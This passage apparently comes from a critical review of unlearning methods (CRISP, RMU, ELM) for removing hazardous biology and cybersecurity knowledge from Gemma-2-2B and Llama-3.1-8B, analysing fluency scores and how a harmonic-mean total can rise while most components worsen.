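**The coherence loss** applies the same formula only at the last layer, on 20 short, harmless explanations of topics such as vaccines and the immune response. It is meant to keep the model's writing natural when a prompt is close to the hazardous subject.

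The total is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+0.99\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

The weights can't be read as a ranking of importance, because the losses are on different scales.

In Gemma-2-2B, CRISP picked a feature that Neuronpedia describes as being about flowers, but that was also active on text about viral replication. It picked another that Neuronpedia describes as being about financial crises, but that was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing such features could affect writing about gardens or banks. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed in either model, but the paper has no ratings of text on subjects so far from the hazardous ones.

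The scores on hazardous biology for Gemma-2-2B after CRISP and DSG measure different things, although they are nearly identical at 29.67 and 29.64 per cent. DSG's score is the share of reliably known questions that the model still answers correctly, from a baseline of 100 per cent, while CRISP's covers both known and unknown questions, from a baseline of 55 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against pooling such results.

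### How the models write afterwards

Ashuach and colleagues gave each model 100 openings about biology, such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking", and generated up to 50 tokens from each with greedy decoding. They did the same for hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity, and also report scores for Harry Potter. The table adds these subjects and RMU to the earlier fluency scores, which run from 0 to 2.

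| Subject and model | Original | CRISP | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.27 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Harry Potter, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Harry Potter, Gemma-2-2B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

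When used to remove knowledge of biology, CRISP lowered Llama's fluency score by 38 per cent and Gemma's by 14 per cent. RMU lowered them by 55 and 29 per cent, and ELM, which also retrains the model, lowered them by 80 and 87 per cent.

The published samples illustrate these scores. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the CRISP version of Llama wrote that the cells "produce viral proteins" and described how a virus manipulates them. The RMU version produced the ungrammatical string "in is in in the is being is". The ELM version wrote "blah blah blah" and then repeatedly wrote that it wouldn't discuss the subject. Given an opening about carcinogens, the RMU version of Gemma repeated one correct sentence over and over, while the ELM version produced a string of formatting codes. The paper shows only one sample per model and method, so the scores are better evidence of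 how often such failures occur.

Multiple-choice questions alone would not have shown most of the damage. After CRISP, Llama's accuracy on harmless biology questions fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 per cent, but its fluency on the same subject fell by more than a third.

Llama's loss of fluency on biology is too large to be due to chance, but Gemma's is less certain. If we use the published standard deviations and treat the texts as independent, Gemma's fall of 0.15 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.01 to 0.31. This interval is rough, because some of the published deviations look too small. For example, ELM's texts from Gemma have an average score of 0.14 and a reported standard deviation of 0.19, but whole-number scores with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.35.

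The test may also favour CRISP. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 20 explanations used in CRISP's coherence loss, wrote the test openings and judged the results. The explanations and the openings cover similar topics, so CRISP was trained on text close to the test. RMU had no such training, although ELM has its own fluency loss. The comparison would be fairer if another model or people wrote the openings, on topics further from the 20 explanations.

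The ranking of the methods depends on the subject. CRISP preserved the most fluency on biology and cybersecurity, but RMU did better on Harry Potter in Llama. ELM, which nearly destroyed the models' writing about biology, beat RMU on cybersecurity. Neither model is consistently easier to edit, since Llama lost more fluency than Gemma on biology but less on cybersecurity.

These ratings, like those from Goyal and colleagues, are for short texts and leave out coherence with any wider context. They also cover only writing close to the removed subject, whereas Muhamed and colleagues rated conversations about almost anything except biology, the subject they removed. Neither study therefore shows both how the model writes about the removed subject and how it writes about everything else.

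### How the total score rose while fluency fell

The table shows the five numbers behind the rise in Llama's overall score on hazardous biology, which Ashuach and colleagues calculate as a harmonic mean:

| Component | Original | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions answered wrongly | 31.71 | 69.07 |
| Harmless biology questions answered correctly | 76.81 | 74.13 |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 61.15 | 60.28 |
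| Fluency, multiplied by 50 | 62.0 | 38.5 |
| Presence of the concept, multiplied by 50 | 88.5 | 79.0 |
| **Harmonic mean** | **56.6** | **60.1** |

For CRISP, the calculation is:

$$\frac{5}{\frac{1}{69.07}+\frac{1}{74.13}+\frac{1}{60.28}+\frac{1}{38.5}+\frac{1}{79}}=\frac{5}{0.0832}\approx60.1$$

Four of the five components got worse, but the total still rose by 3.5 points. The total is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its lowest component. For the original model, that is the share of hazardous questions it gets wrong, so knowing the subject greatly lowers its score. Removing the knowledge raises this component so much that the total can rise even when the others fall a lot.

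With the other four CRISP numbers unchanged, fluency could have fallen to 0.64 out of 2 before the total dropped to the original model's 56.6. Llama could therefore have lost almost half of its fluency and still appeared no worse overall. The total does reflect more severe damage, as with RMU, which reduced fluency to 0.56 and had a total of 52.5.

The size of the improvement also depends on the kind of average. An ordinary mean of the same five numbers gives 64.0 for the original model and 64.2 for CRISP, which is practically no change. Neither average is wrong, but they weight lost fluency against removed knowledge differently. A company releasing a chatbot and a researcher studying how models store facts would probably want different weightings, so both need to see the five numbers separately.

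A single score is also a poor basis for choosing settings. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and chose the best by its accuracy on hazardous questions, harmless questions in the same field and MMLU, without considering fluency. Another CRISP setting might have removed almost as much knowledge and left Llama writing much better, and the same is true of RMU and ELM. Rating 100 texts from each of the 20 best-scoring settings would take 2,000 fluency ratings per method and model. This would be cheap, since all the ratings in the paper cost about $20, and it would show how much each method must reduce fluency to achieve a given fall in accuracy.
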